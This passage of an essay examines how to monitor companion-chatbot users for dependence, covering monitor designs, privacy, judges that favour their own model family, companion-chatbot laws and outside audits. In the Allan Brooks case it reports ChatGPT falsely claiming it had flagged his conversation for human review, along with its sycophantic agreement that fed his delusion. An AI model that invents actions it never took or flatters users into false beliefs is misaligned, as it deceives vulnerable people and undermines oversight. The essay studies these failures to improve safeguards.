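That problem affects all three systems. A user can come to depend on a chatbot whose every reply was acceptable, and these supervisors may not detect it. They can still prevent some of the causes. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest, for example, that software could flag farewells in which a companion uses guilt or claims that it will suffer when the user leaves. If the supervisor checks replies before they are shown, the user never has to read the flagged ones.

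The main drawback is delay. Ben-Zion and colleagues warn that if a supervisor noticeably slows the conversation, people may reject it or switch it off.

### A periodic review of the whole history

A monitor can also read everything a user has written, perhaps once a month. It could then detect that she used to mention friends every weekend and no longer does, that her conversations have moved from nine in the evening to three in the morning, or that she has twice said goodbye for good and come back the next day.

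The computing needed for a separate monitor is affordable. Eight weeks of conversation, at 30 exchanges an evening and five evenings a week, come to about 70,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. Many current models can read that in one pass.

The review is slow, though. If a user becomes dependent the day after a monthly review, the next one is four weeks away. The company also has to keep all her conversations, which makes this the most intrusive of the designs. It could save a short summary each week and delete the rest, but whoever writes the summary has to guess what will matter later, and would probably leave out an offhand mention of a Thursday soccer game.

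This design also has the least evidence behind it. Researchers have published tests of monitors that read single messages or single conversations, but no one seems to have tested a monitor that reads months of one person's companion chats and rates their dependence.

### An analysis that flags nobody

The monitor furthest from any one relationship looks for dependence across many users without identifying them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They used Clio, a tool in which language models classify conversations and group similar ones, so the researchers read summaries of the groups instead of the conversations.

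They mainly studied disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They also rated four conditions that might make this more likely, including attachment and "reliance and dependency".

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on a four-level scale. For reliance and dependency, the levels were:

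| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| None | The person uses the AI as one resource among many and functions normally without it. |
| Mild | There are early signs, such as habitual checking or discomfort without the AI, but the person still manages. |
| Moderate | The person has difficulty functioning without the AI and is distressed when it is unavailable. |
| Severe | The person can't function without the AI, and other support has collapsed. |

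One example of mild reliance is someone studying for medical board exams who has started to feel weird studying alone. In an example of severe reliance, the user asks whether to get out of bed, what to wear and whether to eat breakfast.

The instructions for the rater center on the question "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" If the person functions normally, the rating is "none", no matter how often they talk to Claude or how much they like it. I think this is the best short test of dependence in any of these studies, though a transcript often doesn't contain the answer.

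The woman's one comment about feeling uniquely understood would count as "none" on the separate scale for attachment, though a pattern of such comments can count as "moderate". Her rating for dependency would be based on how she gets through an evening without the chatbot, which she hasn't said.

At least 3,850 of the conversations, about one in 390, showed moderate or severe reliance. (The Decoder's figure of one in 2,500 is lower, probably because it counts only severe cases.) In about a quarter of these conversations, the person's other sources of support had collapsed, though most people still had some.

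To check the ratings, a person labeled 50 conversations on the study's seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Exact agreement on reliance and dependency was among the highest. Because only one person labeled the conversations, we don't know how often two people would have agreed. The labeler also worked from the transcripts, so the check doesn't show whether the users were actually dependent.

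The first step also missed some cases. In a check of 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded about 12% of those that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users had already acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted. The researchers didn't make this comparison for dependence, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Still, these findings are a good reason for a monitor to ignore how satisfied the user seems.

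This kind of analysis is meant to show a developer that something about the product needs attention, and it can't help any particular person. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, signs of disempowerment and of the conditions associated with it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't attribute it to the models because it was gradual and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

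They also read each conversation in isolation, so someone who mentioned soccer in one conversation and said in another that they had quit would have looked like two different people.

### One user over eight weeks

To compare the designs, suppose a man moves to a new city and starts using a companion chatbot. The company stores his conversations, but the chatbot starts each evening with an empty context.

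| Week | What happens | Which monitor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He asks for help with work emails and mentions playing soccer with colleagues on Thursdays. | None, since nothing is wrong |
| 2 | He complains about his boss on three evenings. | None, or a false alarm |
| 3 | After an update, the chatbot greets him by saying that it missed him. | A supervisor of replies, before he reads the greeting |
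| 4 | He writes that he skipped soccer to talk to it. | A message screener at once, or a fresh instance that night |
| 5 | He tells it that nobody in the city understands him as it does. | A message screener at once, or a fresh instance that night |
| 6 | The service is down for an evening. The next night he talks until 3 a.m. without mentioning it. | A review of his history, if it includes the times of messages |
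| 7 | He says he is taking a week off from the app. The next night he is back, asking about a recipe. | A review of his history |
| 8 | He asks for help with a message quitting the soccer team because work is busy. | A review of his history, which can connect this with week 4 |

The supervisor of replies acts first, in week 3. It might prevent some of what follows, but it does not assess whether he is dependent. The message screener and the fresh instance both detect the remarks in weeks 4 and 5. Each remark alone is weak evidence, since people skip soccer for many reasons. Neither monitor would flag the recipe or the message to the team.

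A monthly review would show one missed game at the end of week 4. At the end of week 8, it would show much more, including a failed attempt to stop and the loss of his only regular contact with other people. A weekly review would show most of this by the end of week 7, while he was still on the team.

The analysis of many users would never flag him. But if the chatbot told everyone that it had missed them, the company might find that more people canceled plans after the update. It could then remove the greeting for everyone.

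Sharma and colleagues' question is about what the user did on the evening of the outage, and no monitor can tell. He may have gone to bed early. The most useful thing a monitor could do in week 6 is have the chatbot ask him.

### Privacy

People tell companion chatbots things they have told nobody else, and in most of these designs, another system reads them. How much privacy a user loses depends partly on who receives the results. EmoGuard's advice goes only to the chatbot, so no additional person learns anything. A monitor that alerts the company's staff could produce the same rating but leave the user with far less privacy.

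It also matters where the monitor runs, because a review of someone's whole chat history would be much easier to accept if the history never left her laptop. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed the donated chats on their own machines and sent none of the text to outside companies. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a browser-based monitor around a model with freely downloadable weights, partly so that it could eventually run on the user's own device.

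The company could also ask users for permission. *CompanionSim* (2026), which uses simulated conversations to study relationships with AI, notes the ethical problem with compelling people to share their chat histories at scale. An optional monitor avoids that problem, but most of the people who turn it on will already suspect that something is wrong. The woman who asked her chatbot about it might turn on the monitor, but someone who is sure he could stop whenever he liked probably wouldn't.

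### Users who hide the signs

A user who knows about the monitor can avoid saying the things it looks for. No published experiment seems to have measured how many companion users would do this. The closest evidence in *Who's in Charge?* concerns people in crisis. Some described their situation to Claude but hid symptoms from their therapist or doctor, or felt unable to tell them how bad things were. If they thought Claude might pass on what they said, they could start hiding things from it too.

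The users a monitor is meant to identify are also those with the most to hide. Suppose it catches 90% of dependent users, and then a third of them learn to hide the signs or move to an app without a monitor. It would then catch only 60%, and the company, seeing fewer flags, might conclude that its users were getting healthier.

Keeping the monitor secret would reduce this for a while, but users who found out would have good reason to trust the company less. A better answer is to keep the consequences of honesty minor, for example by having the monitor only prompt the chatbot to ask how the user's week went.

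Concealment is much less of a problem when a monitor checks the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot tells a user it missed him, the monitor has that reply even if the user never mentions skipping soccer.

### Flags nobody acts on

Even a monitor that works perfectly helps a user only if someone responds to it. Therapists sometimes ignored warnings about their own clients, and some chatbots recognized distress without suggesting help.

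Human review would take a lot of staff time. The detector in the earlier screening example flagged about 11,300 people per million weekly users. At ten minutes per case, reviewing them would take about 47 full-time reviewers, and most of the flagged users wouldn't be dependent.

Warning the user directly takes fewer resources, and some evidence suggests it can work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without a monitor, and 53.7% when an animated dog in the browser warned them at the moment of manipulation.

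The other three versions of the warning had no significant effect. Two briefed people about manipulation beforehand. The third warned them at the right moment but also made them write a response, and compliance was 63.0%, not statistically distinguishable from either of the other figures. So the details of a warning matter, and requiring a written response didn't help.

People also needed the warning. Participants could flag manipulative messages themselves, but 80% never flagged one. Those who got the successful warning followed less of the advice but still didn't flag more messages.

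A person can ignore a hotel recommendation in a second, but spending fewer evenings with a companion chatbot is harder. Someone who depends on the chatbot may agree with the warning and carry on anyway. People also get used to repeated warnings, and a dependent user would see many of them.

A company therefore needs to decide how to respond to each flag before it turns the monitor on. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring and compounding patterns instead of isolated signs. If the man with the soccer team misses one game, the monitor might do nothing. After the remark in week 5, it could have the chatbot ask whether he is playing on Thursday. If he comes back the day after saying he would take a week off, the chatbot could ask whether he wants help staying away and offer to turn off the app's notifications.

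## How independent the outside assessor must be

The company that makes a chatbot usually also makes the monitor that watches it. The monitor may then share the chatbot's weights, training and maker, and the maker's commercial interest. Each of these can cause a different error, so a company can truthfully call a monitor independent in one respect even if the monitor shares the rest with the chatbot.

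### What a monitor can share with the chatbot

| What the company separates | Example | Error this removes |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | A fresh instance of the same model reads the transcript | Leniency toward text in the model's own turn, and pressure to please the user |
| The weights | A different model from the same company | Mistakes peculiar to one model, and its preference for its own text |
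| The training | A model that another company trained with different data and rewards | Tastes and blind spots common to a whole family of models |
| The maker | An outside group writes the criteria and sets the threshold | A definition of dependence that happens to suit the product |
| The commercial interest | An assessor who earns the same whatever the result | Pressure to find few problems, or to do nothing about them |

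An assessor with different weights may be less independent than it seems. Companies often train their large and small models on much of the same data and toward the same written principles. If that training leads both models to classify "I'll always be here for you" as ordinary kindness, the small one won't flag the remark when the large one makes it.

A company could instead license a rival's model as its monitor. The monitor would then have different weights and training from the company's own model, but the company would still write its instructions and decide what to do when it flags a problem. If the company defines dependence as ten hours of use a day, it will find very little dependence, however good the monitor is.

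Commercial interest is the hardest source of bias to remove. An outside auditor that writes its own criteria may still want the developer's business next year, much as a forensic examiner may come to favor the view of the lawyer who hired him. A rival company has the opposite interest, because it gains if the chatbot looks harmful. The assessor with the smallest stake is probably one paid by neither the developer nor a rival, but by a source such as a regulator or a public research fund.

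A fresh instance costs almost nothing to run, while an assessor with no stake needs separate funding and permission to read private conversations. So it matters how large each error is.

### Models that favor their own family

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favor answers from other models in their family, meaning models from the same developer, such as the GPT models or the Claude models. Nine models from four families each answered 596 prompts, then rated all 5,364 answers. Three people also rated each answer.

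The human ratings matter because a model might rate its relatives highly simply because they write good answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore split each model's rating into several parts:

rating = general leniency + (sensitivity × human rating) + own-answer bonus + family bonus

Suppose human raters give the same score to two answers, one from a model in the judge's family and one from a model in another family. If the judge consistently scores the answer from its own family higher, the difference is the family bonus.

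GPT and Claude judges gave related models such a bonus, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were mostly small, but nearly all the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. A shift of 0.02, about the size of a judge's bias toward its own answers, could therefore decide which of two strong models came first.

A newer study, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models and found the bias in all four families. No model judged its own answers. Each judge compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts and saw every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

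Awuni and colleagues show that it is misleading to measure a judge's family bias by how much more often it prefers its own family's answers than other families' answers, because some families write better answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased (16 percentage points) and the Yi judge looks unbiased. But Qwen wrote the best answers in the group and Yi the worst, so a perfectly fair judge would also have preferred Qwen's.

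The better test keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons when Qwen judged and 54.4% when the other families did. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. In both cases, the win rate was about 7.6 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family. The average difference across the four families was 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

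Familiarity may explain much of this preference. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The judges gave tokens in related models' answers a typical probability of about 50%, and those in other families' answers 25%. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference. If it does, a monitor that another company had trained on the first company's output could share the bias.

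These are older, openly available models, and their task was to choose the better answer. We can't use a 6.7-point shift in those choices to estimate how many dependent users a monitor would miss. Family bias, like a model's preference for its own text, should matter most when the monitor judges the chatbot's part in a user's dependence.

A judge from another family can also judge badly. The judges in this study chose a different winner in 55.4% of the pairs when the two answers appeared in the opposite order, which is a much bigger problem than a few points of favoritism.

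### One company's models grading each other

*Who's in Charge?* analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using Claude models to rate them. Family bias could have made its estimates of harm too low. That bias would distort a comparison over time less, provided it stayed about the same. The study reported that signs of disempowerment had become more common, so a company's own models can produce results that are unfavorable to the company.

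Comparisons between companies are more vulnerable to bias. Suppose company A's monitor flags 4% of conversations with A's chatbot and 8% of those with B's, while B's monitor, reading the same conversations, flags 7% of A's and 8% of B's. Company A would be tempted to announce from its own results that its chatbot is safer, but the two chatbots look nearly equal in B's results. At least one of the monitors is probably too lenient toward its own company's chatbot. A monitor from a third company could help show which.

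Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest using ratings from an independent judge, such as trained people, to estimate the bias and subtract it. If a company has no such ratings, they suggest using a panel of models from several families. A panel helps less if its members make the same mistakes, which is likely if they were all trained on similar text.

The first remedy is better for a company that still wants to use its own models. It also requires collecting human labels, which the company needs anyway to check whether the monitor works.

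### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025, ChatGPT led Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's fate depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the conversation lasted about 300 hours over roughly three weeks. That is about 14 hours a day, which would have been good reason for even a monitor that only counted hours to flag him.

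Brooks suffered from a delusion, which is different from dependence, but few other cases show so clearly what happened in the conversation and what the company did about it.

When Brooks realized that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it that someone needed to report this to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he asked whether that was true, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later, it said the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident.

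Steven Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) analyzes the full transcript, with Brooks's permission. Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, asked the company whether ChatGPT could do what it had said. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or see whether any automatic flags existed.

Adler also ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers on part of the conversation, using ones from the set that Phang and colleagues had used to study emotional use of ChatGPT. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*).

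These figures would mean more if compared with figures for users who were fine, because ChatGPT was prone to flattery at the time and the same classifiers might have flagged many of its replies to them too. Adler also knew how the conversation had turned out before he ran the classifiers. But if even half of the flags were right, the conversation needed attention.

### Two separate failures

ChatGPT's false report was a failure of self-monitoring, though not of judgment about the user. It agreed when Brooks said something was badly wrong, but then described actions it had not taken and could not take. Preventing this doesn't require an independent assessor. A developer can give the model an accurate list of what it can do, as Adler recommends, and test whether it describes its abilities honestly. If the product lets the model request a review, a log the model can't edit would show whether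 it made the request.

The other failure was that nobody acted on the signs. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety system. Zeff reports that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running any such classifiers on ChatGPT conversations at the time. The case therefore shows that OpenAI had a suitable detector, but not that anyone there saw the flags and ignored them.

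Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He objected, and the next reply was a generic message about AI systems making things up. He sent more details, but Adler found no sign that they reached anyone who could change things. Brooks had detected the problem himself and reported it to people, and the company still did nothing useful.

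OpenAI's classifiers flagged most of its model's messages to Brooks, so they were not lenient toward the model. Replacing them with another company's classifiers would not have helped him. He needed someone at OpenAI whose job was to read the flags and who had the authority to respond. Checking whether such a person exists requires an outsider with access to the company's records.

According to Nolan, Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from an outside opinion, which came from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini was made by a different company, had different weights and training, and had not spent three weeks agreeing with him. We can't tell from this case which of these differences mattered.

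OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

### Two very different figures for emotional use

Outsiders can also study a chatbot's effects without its maker's help. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional engagement. By contrast, a 2025 paper that used OpenAI's own data put companionship and social or emotional issues at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages.

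Both figures can be right because they measure very different things. The 30.5% is 406 of 1,332 complaints from the week after GPT-5's release in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew the older, warmer GPT-4o. People who felt they had lost a companion had a strong reason to complain that week, much more than people who used ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets. Across all three years, posts about therapy or companionship made up about 3.5% of the total, far closer to OpenAI's figure.

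The 30.5% also depends on a fairly broad definition. Of the 406 posts, 164 were about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship. The other 242 were mostly about emotional limits on the model or relationships like companionship, and some expressed grief over lost conversations. If only the 164 were counted, the share would be about 12%.

OpenAI's figure is weak in a different way because it counts messages instead of people. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages a week. If two of them send only emotional messages, 2% of all messages are emotional. If all 100 people send two emotional messages each, the share is also 2%. Two people may be in serious trouble in the first case and none in the second.

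Neither figure measures dependence. Dai and colleagues argue that the gap between them is some evidence of how much emotional use matters to people, and that frequency of use can't show this by itself. That seems right, although Reddit users are more likely than the public to be young, male and well educated, and people post about what upsets them.

The study also found that posts about therapy and about attachment to ChatGPT both began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues built a system that monitors the forum for such changes and ran it on the old posts. It would have raised an alert about therapy on October 29, 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged any such effect.

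The researchers didn't need OpenAI's permission to do the analysis, but they chose the topic to track after they knew it would matter. The result also depended on how the system represented the topic, and the earliest version raised no alert.

The study was also not fully independent of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and had no stake in ChatGPT's reputation, but they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to label the posts. That is probably harmless for sorting Reddit posts by topic.

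### What the law requires

Laws on companion chatbots could settle who has to look for dependence and who checks the result. So far they mostly leave both jobs to the company:

| Law | What the provider must look for | Who assesses the user | Who checks the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures (2026) | Excessive dependence or addiction, extreme emotions and threats to life | The provider | Provincial internet regulators, who review the provider's own safety reports each year |
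| California's SB 243 (2025) | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | The provider | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which gets annual reports from July 2027, and courts if an injured person sues |
| New York's companion law (2025) | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | The provider | The state attorney general, who can seek penalties |

China is the only one of the three to address dependence directly. Its rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. The draft went furthest, calling on providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

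The final rules took effect on July 15, 2026. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarizes them article by article. It lists a duty to respond when a user shows signs of dependence, but no general duty to assess dependence. Responding to signs requires looking for them, yet the summary mentions no standard for how well a provider must look. A separate duty to identify safety risks to users promptly may partly fill this gap.

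The required response is also modest. The provider must show a pop-up reminding the user that the content comes from an AI, and another reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. Most people who depend on a chatbot already know it is an AI. In Fang and colleagues' trial, even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day, so the two-hour reminder would rarely have appeared.

China's rules may have more effect through their limits on design. They forbid providers from inducing dependence, catering to users so excessively that it damages their real relationships, or designing services to replace real social interaction. A regulator can enforce these limits without working out whether any particular user is dependent.

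Providers must assess the safety of their own services before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial regulators review the written reports. If a provider has skipped an assessment, regulators can order one and inspect the company on site. The fines specific to these rules are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which a large company could easily afford, but regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

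The rules cover work assistants and question-answering services only if they involve ongoing emotional interaction. That is sensible in principle, but a provider may not notice when its work assistant has become a user's companion.

California's SB 243 and New York's law both require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human, and California requires a similar reminder for users the company knows to be minors. Xin (2026) compares China's draft with these two laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and concludes that the American approach leaves users to shape the relationship and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. Neither protocol would apply to the woman who asked her chatbot whether she relied on it too much.

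The reports that California will collect are a weak check even on how companies handle emergencies. Companies must describe their protocols and say how many times they referred users to crisis services. A low number could mean that few users were at risk or that the company's detector missed most of those who were.

Neither state's law requires the detector to be separate from the chatbot, and the summary of China's rules includes no such requirement. A company could comply by having the chatbot watch its own conversations for trouble.

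### Newer American laws

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion bot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. It lists the laws' common themes as disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, safeguards for minors, crisis protocols and a ban on posing as a licensed professional.

California has since gone further for children by passing SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. Brinsa (2026) explains in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* that companies will have to assess risks to children before they release a new chatbot, and that others will be able to audit chatbot safety. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, so some adults may benefit too.

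New York has also passed a law for minors, effective January 1, 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bans 12 categories of unsafe features, including chatbots that pretend to be human. Like China's limits on design, these bans regulate what the company builds, so nobody has to diagnose the user.

### The developer's reply

A developer can reply that only it has the data and can act in time. When a user writes that she has nobody else, an outside auditor doesn't see the message and can't change what the chatbot says next. Sending every conversation to outsiders would also seriously invade users' privacy.

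This is a good argument for letting the developer run the monitor, but a poor one for making the developer the only judge of whether the monitor works. Companies keep their own accounts because nobody else could, but outside auditors still check those accounts. An audit of a monitor can take weeks without harming anyone, because the monitor keeps running during the audit.

The company's control of the data also lets it control what the public learns. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. The overall picture could therefore be too favorable even if every published figure is accurate.

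The company has the data, but users can often export their own conversations, as Brooks did for Adler, and China's rules require providers to let users copy their chat histories.

### Outside audits

An auditor can test a chatbot without seeing anyone's private conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit that ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each to test whether chatbots encourage or resist delusional and conspiratorial thinking. The audit compared the chat products with the programming interface that developers use to reach the same models. Researchers almost always test through the programming interface, but the public uses the chat products, which may add instructions, memory or safeguards.

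Audits like this one examine the chatbot's conduct. To examine the monitor, an auditor needs some cooperation from the company. The auditor could create 50 test accounts, have simulated users show increasing signs of dependence over several weeks, and then ask the company for the monitor's records. The auditor should look at how many accounts the monitor flagged, how long it took and what the company did afterward. The auditor could also write to the support team as a distressed user, which would test the part of the system that failed Brooks.

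The company shouldn't know which accounts are tests. Otherwise its staff may answer those messages with unusual care.

### Access for researchers

Researchers can also study real conversations that users donate. Stanford HAI describes a dataset of delusional spirals in which people's relationships and careers fell apart, and one participant died by suicide. No simulation could show those consequences. But donors are often people for whom something has gone badly wrong, so such a dataset can't show how common the problem is.

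Answering that question requires company data, which the company can share without handing over transcripts. Researchers could write their own criteria, send the company a program that applies them, and get back only totals. The researchers would define dependence, and the conversations would stay on the company's servers. Someone would still have to confirm that the company ran the program on all its data.

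The law can limit closer access. China's rules forbid providers to share users' conversations with third parties unless the user explicitly consents or another law allows it. This protects users from advertisers, but it also means an outside researcher usually needs each user's consent, and the users most worried about losing their chatbot may be the least likely to give it.

### Clinicians who review samples

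A company could also have outside clinicians read a sample of conversations and compare their judgments with the monitor's. The clinicians don't share the model's weights or training, and if someone other than the company pays them, they are also independent of its commercial interests.

Dependence is rare, so the sample must be chosen carefully. In the earlier screening example, about 12% of the people the detector flagged were dependent. If clinicians reviewed 300 randomly chosen flagged users, they would find about 36 who were dependent and could estimate the percentage to within about 4 points.

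Finding the people the monitor missed is much harder. In that example, it missed 150 dependent people per million users. They were among the nearly 989,000 users it did not flag, or about one in 6,600. Clinicians who reviewed 1,000 of these unflagged users at random would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one dependent person. They would do better to concentrate on users the monitor almost flagged, users who complained to the support team, and users who reported dependence in a questionnaire.

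As with the labels for testing self-monitoring, at least two clinicians should judge each case, and they should interview some of the users who agree to it.

The company shouldn't choose the cases. If it selects 300 conversations that its monitor handled well, even clinicians with no ties to it will honestly report that the monitor works. The clinicians need to draw the sample themselves from a complete list of accounts, with the names removed.
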